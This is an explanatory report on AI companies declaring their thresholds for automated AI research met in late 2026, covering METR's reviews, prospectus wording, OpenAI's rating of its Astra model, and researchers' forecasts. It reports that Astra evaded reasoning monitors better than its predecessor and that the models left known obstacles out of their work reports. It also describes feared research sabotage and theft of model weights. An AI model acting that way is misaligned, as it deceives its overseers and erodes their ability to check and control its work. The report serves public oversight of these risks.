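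Naam's figures and METR's finding can both be correct. METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and an assistant that reliably does 16-minute jobs can be very useful to someone who assigns dozens a day. The short length of these tasks is therefore weak evidence against a doubling, but better evidence against the next step in the argument, that agents will begin to run research by themselves and speed it up much more. METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, but did not think they were driving progress in October.

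## What happened when companies reported reaching their own thresholds?

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. A week later, OpenAI announced that a model it was releasing had reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its own policy. Until then, both companies had reported that their released models were below these thresholds. Anthropic had published two long arguments that year that its models were below its threshold, and METR reviewed both.

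### A sound conclusion on thin evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in some field. METR read that section of the report, along with some non-public material, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

METR considered the staff survey weak evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small sample. METR's more serious objection was to Anthropic's reasoning, which had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate it. This was the relevant case under the policy Anthropic adopted that same month, because a model might compress two years of progress into one while people still ran the research.

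METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. But by then it also had results from its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field. So some of the evidence for the conclusion came after Anthropic had released the model. A lack of public reports is weak evidence about what a model does inside the company that made it.

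METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, offer finer answer options and report leading indicators (signs of faster progress that appear before the resulting models do). Anthropic planned changes to the public version of its report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers those changes and reaches the same verdict.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

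Anthropic's next risk report, published on August 14, covered February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, and its best task-based tests had saturated. Once every new model scores near the top of a test, the test can't measure how far any of them is from the threshold. Anthropic also revealed that it had built but not released a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

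That left the pace of research as the main evidence. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The report cited leading indicators of acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, though it thought its models had since been "a key factor" in maintaining the faster pace.

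METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in a private version of the report, and it thought the public version understated the speedup, according to Zinner. Anthropic's phrase was accurate, but a reader couldn't tell whether it meant 1.2 or 1.97. An acceleration of 1.2 would have been far below Anthropic's threshold, while 1.97 was 1.5% short of it, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely.

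METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed an "early warning threshold". The two judgments are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

People who accept the same numbers can still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the policy's wording is ambiguous. On a strict reading, AI alone must double the pace of progress expected without it, and Anthropic would fall short if AI makes progress perhaps 1.7 times as fast, as METR's November figures imply. But the policy also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, which would be pointless if AI had to supply all of it. According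 to thezvi, Cotra read the policy alongside METR's November assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's public estimates rose over the fall. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September to describe its tests and risks, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. A later card for a Haiku model estimated about 1.7. These estimates may not measure exactly the same thing as METR's 1.97, but someone who saw only the published ones would have thought Anthropic was still approaching a threshold that, according to its private figures, it had practically reached by August.

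### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires a prospectus that describes the risks to investors. It filed one on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and November 10. Zinner compared what Anthropic wrote about acceleration in the three versions.

On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On November 2, it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration in time. The speedup that began in late 2025 would fit that description. In the same version, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy. On November 10, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also deleted a sentence stating that it had not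 designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The November 2 admission is awkward for the policy. Safeguards that begin at a threshold depend on the company knowing when it has reached that threshold, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had once missed a change of this kind. The admission also strengthens the case for acting on expectations.

METR published its assessment on November 5, between the two amendments. Anthropic had written "imminently" three days earlier, so it already thought the threshold was close before the public could react to METR's findings. It's unclear from the filings whether METR's work affected the final decision.

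Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page as of November 12, so investors and everyone else had to learn of it from a paragraph about risks in a share offering. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay very critical of Anthropic, points out that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is a reason to believe what the company wrote there. Companies also have a motive to list every possible risk in a prospectus, since investors may sue over one the company left out. That motive could explain "may imminently meet", but it less easily explains a statement that the company has met the threshold, which asserts that something has happened.

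Anthropic's prospectus presents self-improvement as both a risk and a source of profit. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of the business plan is to "close the loop" of AI improving AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

### How could the newest model fall short?

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the day before the determination. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This does not contradict the filing, which concerned the whole company's rate of progress rather than one model.

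Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its whole research staff, so only the threshold's other route, a doubling in the pace of progress, was in question. Anthropic can meet the threshold that way if it will "observe or expect" a doubling. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic's models used to gain 15 points a year on its index, so a doubling means 30. The trend across all models up to the newest release might be 28 points a year. If the models still in development seem likely to raise the trend to 32, Anthropic could truthfully write that the released model didn't meet the threshold and that it expected the company to meet it.

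Declaring the threshold met on the basis of expectations is the more cautious choice. Anthropic could easily have cited its newest model as a reason to wait, and most of the researchers involved had thought the July models fell short. On the other hand, the policy attached few new duties to the declaration, so Anthropic gave up little by making it. The declaration also came nine days before the shares began trading, when a claim of rapidly improving technology might attract some investors and frighten others.

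Forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. METR listed "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from communicating. In the filing, Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that further reports would follow.

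On November 5, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish wrote that the company planned to publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic does not appear to have done so by the start of December. That analysis would be the natural place to explain the forecasts.

### OpenAI's "High" rating

In July, OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement. On November 17, it released two new models, Astra and Sol, and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI determined that Astra met the threshold and Sol did not, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same ratings.

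OpenAI called Astra its first *externally released* model to reach the level, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached it earlier.

The High threshold concerns how much a model helps researchers, with a mid-career engineer as the yardstick, but the five tests that thezvi lists measure something narrower. In one, Astra had to find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, using their code and logs. In another, it had to write small programs that ran faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip. In the other three, it had to cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an already trained model within a fixed budget, and build models that make predictions from competition data. A good score on all five would show that a model can do parts of an engineer's job, but OpenAI had to use judgment to decide how much that would help researchers. thezvi thought the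 tests didn't give a great picture but were good enough when combined with experience from internal use.

The models' overall scores also show how much the classification depends on judgment. Astra and Sol scored nearly the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but only one was classified as reaching the threshold. They differed substantially on several other tests, which may justify the different classifications.

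OpenAI published evidence closer to the definition in a November report on its research. It asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken at face value, 60 people with agents would get about as much done as 100 without, or 1.67 times as much per person. If every researcher had an assistant as useful as a colleague, the figure would be 2, so the survey result is close to the High threshold but a little short of it. But the question was hypothetical, the figure is a median, and METR has repeatedly found that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

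In the same report, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A mid-career engineer who failed that often at writing such code would soon lose the job, but agents cost less and can work on dozens of tasks at once, so they may still be worth as much as a good engineer. OpenAI wrote that humans were "still central to AI development" and that nobody should read its report as "an intention to pursue full RSI".

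### What the companies did differently

OpenAI released Astra on the day it published the rating. This was allowed under the company's policy, which requires a halt only at the Critical level. OpenAI wrote that it had expanded its monitoring for misaligned behavior and strengthened the containment of models during training and testing.

It was mainly concerned about two dangers. The first was that a model might corrupt research that later decisions depend on, for instance by altering test results, producing unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. The corrupted work could look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but it could weaken the safeguards on future models if checks missed it. The second was that a research agent might obtain passwords or copies of a model's weights, the parameters that hold its abilities.

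OpenAI also found behaviors that make these dangers harder to guard against. In some tests, Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra and Sol were more likely than the predecessor to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. thezvi thought that monitors watching both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but only for now. When the goal is to protect research, it is especially bad for a model to help more with the research while reporting on it less completely.

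OpenAI had made its larger changes before the rating, in response to incidents. It had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Staff time spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the Hugging Face break-in in July. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes arrangements for outside assessors to work on site. The assessors come from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, and the protocol covers conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

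Anthropic's delay in training its next model made headlines on November 30, but Tech Trenches noticed that the company had already disclosed in its October 26 prospectus that it had chosen to wait "more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. That was 15 days before the determination that it had met its threshold, so meeting the threshold can't have caused the delay, though expecting to meet it might have. Amodei wrote that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay either, in a post reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

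| Measure | When it became public | Relation to the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | October 26, with more detail on November 30 | Came before it |
| Anthropic moves more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards | November 30 | Came after it; not clearly a result |
| Anthropic holds back general release of new frontier models | November 30 | Depends on detecting misuse better |
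| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | November 30 | Came after it, and aims directly at the feedback loop |
| OpenAI cuts off internet access for its most capable models in training | By November 17 | Followed security incidents |
| OpenAI lets outside assessors work on site | November 16 | Kept a promise from September |
| OpenAI expands monitoring and containment | November 17 | Came with the rating |

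The figure for reassigned employees comes from *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), which draws on the news agency AFP.

None of these measures requires a person to approve particular research decisions. Yet Anthropic warned in the prospectus that, as Claude speeds up the company's work, it might lose sight of some of its processes until people could no longer easily understand or control them. To address this, it plans to record critical development work and have AI search the records. The 14-day wait comes closest to putting people back in charge, because it gives them time to study a model before it starts to shape its successor.

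### How much would a waiting period slow the loop?

During the 14 days, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety, security and alignment work. Its researchers can keep using the previous model for everything else, so they only go without the new model's improvements in that other work for two weeks. If Anthropic keeps finishing a frontier model every month or two, as it did between July and October, 14 days is a quarter to a half of the time between models. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would be as long as that gap or longer. Each model would often still be waiting when its successor finished training, and researchers would always be working with an older one.

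Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A control rod absorbs neutrons, which can bring the k of Yudkowsky's reactor example below 1 and stop the chain reaction. A waiting period lengthens the time between gains without changing their size, so improvements that compound would keep compounding, but more slowly. It more closely resembles a delay that already exists in reactors, where a small share of neutrons emerge seconds or minutes after an atom splits. Without this delay, a reaction with k slightly above 1 would grow too fast for operators to control. So the comparison still supports Amodei's proposal, provided that somebody uses the extra time well.

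Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders would know whether anyone did. The exemption depends on which work makes models safer and which makes them more capable, and Anthropic alone decides that. Alignment work often makes models more useful too, so the two are hard to separate even in good faith. Nobody outside the company saw the original date for the delayed training run or will see it begin. Evaluators working inside Anthropic could check both, which would make the promise much more credible.

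Tech Trenches also thought six weeks was short compared with the roughly four months, from February to June, that Anthropic had held back Mythos. Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If they are that close, Anthropic doesn't have the clear lead that would require it to delay under its own policy, so the wait was voluntary.

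### Rivals and governments

Neither declaration seems to have drawn much official response in the United States. President Trump's administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and Trump had disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Amodei's new essay was partly an attempt to get Congress to act. Besides the waiting period, which a qualified agency could extend, he proposed other principles for legislation and called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI build its successor with no human involvement.

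Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that the plan would fail if the regulator did. He argued that Amodei had spent pages on making AI behave well and none on the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expected rules aimed at companies with large legal teams to protect those companies from newcomers. This second objection is weaker against a waiting period than against most regulation, since a waiting period would bind only companies that train frontier models and would burden the fastest of them most.

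On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI called for shared limits of a different kind. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each new capability threshold, starting by proving that they could monitor their systems, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Altman wrote that there should be limits on how smart AI can get relative to people, and that these limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Thirteen days earlier, OpenAI had released a model that was better at evading some monitoring than its predecessor. A rule like the one OpenAI proposed might have required it to show first that this didn't matter.

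Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The latest came out on November 18, eight days after Anthropic's determination and one day after OpenAI's rating.

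## Have the most worried researchers raised their own bar?

In May 2026, six months before Anthropic declared its threshold met, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Many people who had warned about self-improving AI did not treat this as the warning sign. Perhaps they had never thought of coding that way, or perhaps they discounted it once it had happened, as people have often done with AI's achievements.

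### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as real intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck wrote in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979), that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this wasn't thinking. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler had said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

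Chess is the classic case. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov the following year.

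Hofstadter had a good reason to change his mind. Deep Blue searched millions of positions a second but could only play chess, so his guess had been wrong. The AI effect is a pattern in what people say, and some of those people are learning what a task involves. A new criterion looks more like an excuse when it appears only after a machine has met the old one.

The term usually describes people who play down AI, but someone alarmed by AI could have a similar motive. If AI writes the code and no intelligence explosion follows, a forecaster can defend the theory by saying that writing code was never the threshold. Finding out whether this happened requires checking what people said beforehand and separating dates from criteria. Someone who now expects a milestone in 2031 instead of 2027 hasn't changed what counts as reaching it.

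### Kokotajlo and Lifland

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, titled its section on early 2026 "Coding Automation". Lifland recalled in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview, that AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast at that point in the scenario, and the intelligence explosion comes in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore wrote, within two months of Anthropic's first preview of Claude Code, that AI would do much of the coding well before the dangerous stage. They published their criterion before AI had met the older one, so the AI effect can't explain it.

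Their forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) have moved a great deal, though. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the year by which each researcher thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, which they now define as AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
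|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when AI 2027 came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About a year and a half sooner | About a year and a half sooner |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, while AI was taking over more and more coding, Kokotajlo's forecast date moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. This part of their record most resembles the AI effect.

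The main cause was the forecasting model they published in December 2025, which put full coding automation three to five years later than their previous model. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model assumed that if AI doubled research productivity, progress would run twice as fast forever, even though ideas become harder to find. It also contained a bug that made the early speedups too large. Slower expected growth in computing and staff added about a year, as did including experiment compute, which the old model had left out. Revised estimates of how quickly AI is learning to do longer tasks added roughly another year.

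The two-year item comes closest to discounting AI-written code, since it lowers the value of an AI that codes well but not completely. But it corrects a mistake that didn't depend on how well AI could code. Kokotajlo also wrote at the time that his own intuition pointed to an earlier date and that he was mostly deferring to the model. He was unimpressed by talk of AI's limitations, because AI had overcome one supposed limitation after another for ten years.

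Several newspapers reported in January that he had pushed back his forecast, and the AI Futures Project complained that they had exaggerated the change. The newspapers had compared the year that AI 2027 treated as most likely with the new median. The median is usually later than the most likely year because the forecasts allow for very long delays. Lifland said on AXRP that the most likely year had hardly moved.

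In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again, moving Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a human three years. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. He estimated that the length of tasks AI can do was doubling every four months, so at a steady rate the lower requirement alone would bring the milestone forward by about six months.

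He lowered his requirement after seeing an impressive model, whereas the AI effect would have led him to raise it. But since one model could reduce the requirement by two-thirds, it is better understood as a guess about where the bar lies. The bar itself, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, didn't change.

In August, AI Futures Project changed its method to give the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the level needed for an automated coder at 20, and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. The new method didn't postpone the date, since his April forecast, which relied on task length, had been mid-2028. A postponement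 would have made the change look suspicious. However, the group conceded that it might have been "subconsciously biased" towards its existing views in choosing the numbers.

Research taste provides a better test, because it is the skill that people most often say a coding AI lacks. If worried researchers kept raising the bar, they would find reasons to dismiss progress on taste as well. The August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland responded by raising his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which speeds up his forecast, though he could reasonably have objected that the hard part of taste is judging work whose answers nobody can check yet. His co-author Brendan Halstead thought the results were also a sign that human-level coding was nearer than they had guessed.

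### Greenblatt, Cotra and Mowshowitz

Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization whose essays show a similar swing. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 at about 15%, down from 25% at the beginning of 2025. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) instead predicted clearly faster progress in 2026 than in 2025. It also reported that, on software tasks that are easy to check, AI could handle jobs about 20 times as long as METR's tests suggested, while the writer had wrongly expected a factor of only four.

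Greenblatt has consistently doubted that AI speeds up research as a whole by very much. After Anthropic's staff reported fourfold gains with Mythos, he estimated the true increase in labor productivity at about 1.6 times, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. *My picture of the present in AI* gives the same figure for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic shortly before the Mythos announcement, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Under Cotra's square-root assumption, that makes algorithmic progress about 1.26 times as fast, which fits his forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's assessment implies that the true figure at Anthropic was about 1.7 by October, so if METR is right, his forecast was much too low.

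This discounting of reported gains is the nearest thing to the AI effect among the worried researchers. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of 4, while Greenblatt estimated 1.6 and Kokotajlo 2. They had good reasons to discount the reports, since METR's first trial had shown that developers badly overestimate AI's help, and Todd noted that the informal survey leaned towards the heaviest users. But people can keep discounting such reports after they have become more accurate. The researchers' estimates also aren't independent. Kokotajlo drew on a private estimate of 1.7 from Greenblatt, and partly in deference to Greenblatt and Lifland, he assumed uplift would grow more slowly than the surveys implied. If Greenblatt was too pessimistic, the others' estimates share some of his error.

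If these researchers habitually played AI down, though, their errors would all go in one direction, and they go in both. In August the AI Futures Project judged that AI was advancing at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. It had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping with research when the scenario came out. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research put the chance that AI of the kind Anthropic predicted would arrive by then at about 6%. It wished that Anthropic had made its prediction more precise and added intermediate steps, so that events could prove it right or wrong.

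Cotra explicitly lowered her bar before AI wrote much code. In 2020 she published a report estimating when AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with a median of 2050. Two years later she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she no longer thought AI would need to do nearly everything a remote worker can do. She now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most machine-learning research and engineering, which would speed up AI progress many times over.

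In November 2026 she judged from METR's assessment that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Her 2022 position did not require her to say this, because a doubling of the pace is well short of "many times over". She also did not use the stricter reading of the policy's wording, though she could have.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote that METR's findings did not surprise him. He made only minor changes to his views because he had already made the major ones. He thought people who were now changing their minds a lot were probably wise to do so but must have made a mistake earlier. It is easy to claim afterwards not to have been surprised, but Mowshowitz could cite Anthropic's own estimate, published six weeks earlier, of a speedup of at least 1.5.

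He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that if it comes that quickly it is likely to kill everyone. So he has a higher milestone in view, but he is already alarmed. He also wrote that a doubling put events several months ahead of AI 2027, whereas the AI Futures Project had found them behind it. The project's grading, published in August before METR's report, averaged several kinds of prediction.

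### Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's threshold in 2013 was an AI skilled at building AIs, so he didn't need to raise it when AI began to write code. The policies he has proposed since then don't depend on AI having that skill. In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, he called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and to lower the cap as training became more efficient. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for an international ban on the race to superintelligence.

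A limit on computing power takes effect long before AI can improve itself. In 2013 he was asking when an explosion could begin, and later he was asking when governments should act, so the two positions aren't strictly comparable. But he has not demanded more evidence of danger as AI improved. His record is less informative than Kokotajlo's because he already wanted AI development to stop, so he could not call for anything stronger when AI learned to code.

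### Twenty-five researchers in 2025

All these people publish their views, and many know one another. Field and colleagues interviewed a wider group of 25 researchers. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were in universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews the researchers described it as a risk that makes other risks worse, and in 17 they worried that people would be too slow to understand or control what was happening. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although 16 doubted, on technical grounds, that growth would be explosive.

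In 22 of the interviews, the researchers discussed milestones that would change their minds. Coding ability came up most often, eight times. Demonstrations that AI can do research by itself came up five times, and measured gains in researchers' productivity three times. A professor at a Chinese university said that a model able to write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code would be a milestone, because it could rewrite most of PyTorch, the software that many researchers use to build AI models. A researcher at a nonprofit suggested watching for AI that makes AI researchers ten times as productive.

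Some researchers treated coding as a sign even after AI had begun to do a lot of it. Fifteen of the 25 also distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas or judging them, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. They made this distinction before AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic, but several months after Claude Code came out.

Interviewing the same 25 people again about the milestones they chose would be a good test of whether they have raised their bar. By November 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting twelvefold gains, which appear to pass the nonprofit researcher's mark, and AI could often complete very large software tasks that are easy to check. If the people who chose these milestones now dismissed them only because nothing terrible had happened, that would be an example of the AI effect among people who fear AI.

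Some of them expected this problem. They disagreed about whether governments or companies should set red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response if AI crossed them. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract risk behind it. A researcher at a leading company thought that AI might reach any threshold chosen now and that this would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". This is a sensible warning about crude thresholds, but someone who would never accept any threshold would say the same thing.

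The counts are approximate. Field alone sorted the interviews into themes, and used Claude to classify interviewees' positions for some of the figures. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies to keep their most capable research systems increasingly to themselves, but elsewhere in the paper only half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question did.

The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while the academics were more doubtful. A former company researcher said that people inside remembered earlier arguments against progress, which "just turned out to be false". Others thought that believers tend to join these companies, and that the companies have reason to exaggerate to please investors.

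### The sceptics

Anthropic's 80% figure drew sceptical replies in June 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected them. Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA, expected recursive self-improvement (RSI) to take longer than Anthropic did. The policy researcher Miles Brundage said he was "not that RSI pilled" compared with some others. The article described RSI as distant and said it would probably take several breakthroughs. Many observers pointed to the gap between agents that code on request and agents that run the whole effort.

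These replies came after the achievement they discount, so they fit the AI effect better than anything in Kokotajlo's record. Taken alone, they don't show whether these people had previously set a lower bar. Some sceptics have an earlier record. Matthew Barnett answered Anthropic by pointing to bottlenecks in data and computing, the same objection he had made to fast-takeoff forecasts when he was at Epoch AI. Field and colleagues cite an older essay by the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued that diminishing returns would prevent an intelligence explosion. Neither argument depends on who writes the code, so AI's progress at coding gave neither man a reason to change his argument.

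Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of current AI, did not raise his bar for coding between 2022 and 2024. In 2022 he listed five things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029. One was to reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description or through conversation with a non-expert, without just gluing together existing libraries. AI had become far better at programming by December 2024, when he made a bet with Brundage about what it would be able to do by the end of 2027, but the list of tasks in the bet included the same condition.

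Hofstadter went further and stopped discounting AI. In a 2023 interview, he said the progress of language models had shaken some of his deepest beliefs and that he found it terrifying.

Marcus's consistency is less impressive than it looks, because his condition was so strict from the start. Professional programmers rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug. AI could take over most of a company's coding without meeting that condition, so he would not need to change it.

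## Can a gradual speedup still work as an alarm?

Whether or not worried researchers raised their bar, the threshold that Anthropic declared met in November is a rate of progress, which specialists have to estimate. The popular warning was about an event, the day when AI would write the code for the next AI.

### What people could check for themselves

The shift to AI writing its successor was never as sudden as the story suggested. Claude took about 15 months to become the main writer of Anthropic's code, and nobody could name the day AI began writing its successor. But a non-specialist could understand the claim, and engineers at the company could confirm it by looking at their own work, with no need to guess what would have happened without AI.

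To say that the pace of progress has doubled, people need a scale of capability and an earlier period to compare with. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the earlier pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the speedup would have been 1.45 instead of 1.9. People who accept the same test scores could therefore still disagree about whether the speedup was large enough to count as an alarm.

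They could also disagree about what they were seeing. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, found that some observers see researchers' use of AI as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see fairly mundane tools in a process that people run. There are also no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches RSI initiative* noted in announcing an $875,000 grant to work on the problem.

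### Why the trend shows up late

A benchmark tests a finished model, so its score reflects research that is already done. Suppose AI doubles the speed of a company's research in January. The improvements from the first three months go into a training run that lasts from April through June, and the company tests the model and releases it in August. The first public score to reflect the faster research appears seven months after the change, and it would take more scores to show a trend.

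Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* dates the start of the acceleration to around October 2025, and METR published its estimate 13 months later. Part of the delay came from METR starting work only in August 2026. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic was already monitoring its research for signs of acceleration when it wrote its February risk report. Anthropic later admitted to investors that it had once noticed an acceleration only afterwards.

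### How many releases would it take?

Suppose a company releases a model every three months and normally gains 16 points a year, so each model scores about 4 points higher than the last. Then the pace doubles, and each model gains about 8. Suppose also that scores typically land about 4 points above or below the trend line (a standard deviation of 4).

The first model after the change should score 4 points above the old trend, but luck alone would put a model that high about one time in six. The second should be 8 points above and the third 12. If s is the scatter, the combined evidence from n releases, measured in standard deviations, is

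(4 / s) × √(1² + 2² + … + n²)

For an 80% chance of passing the usual 95% test, this number has to be about 2.8. With a scatter of 4 points, two releases give 2.2 and three give 3.7, so the company needs three releases, or nine months.

That calculation treats any rise as a change of pace. To rule out a one-time jump from a larger model, an analyst has to ignore how high the new models score and look only at how quickly they improve on one another. The evidence then grows more slowly:

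(4 / s) × √(n(n² − 1) / 12)

Now the company needs five releases, which takes 15 months.

| Typical scatter of scores | Releases needed if a one-time jump is impossible | Releases needed if it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 (6 months) | 3 (9 months) |
| 4 points | 3 (9 months) | 5 (15 months) |
| 8 points | 5 (15 months) | 8 (24 months) |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the analyst knows the old trend exactly and knows when it changed. They also leave out the months of research and training before the first faster model. In the 15-month case, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in two and a half years at the old rate before the test is likely to detect the change.

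With a new model every month and the same scatter of 4 points, the waits would fall from nine months to six and from 15 months to ten. The actual reduction would be smaller, because models a month apart share most of their code and data, so an unusually good score is likely to recur in the next one. Still, a company can run the test sooner than the public can, because it sees its unreleased models.

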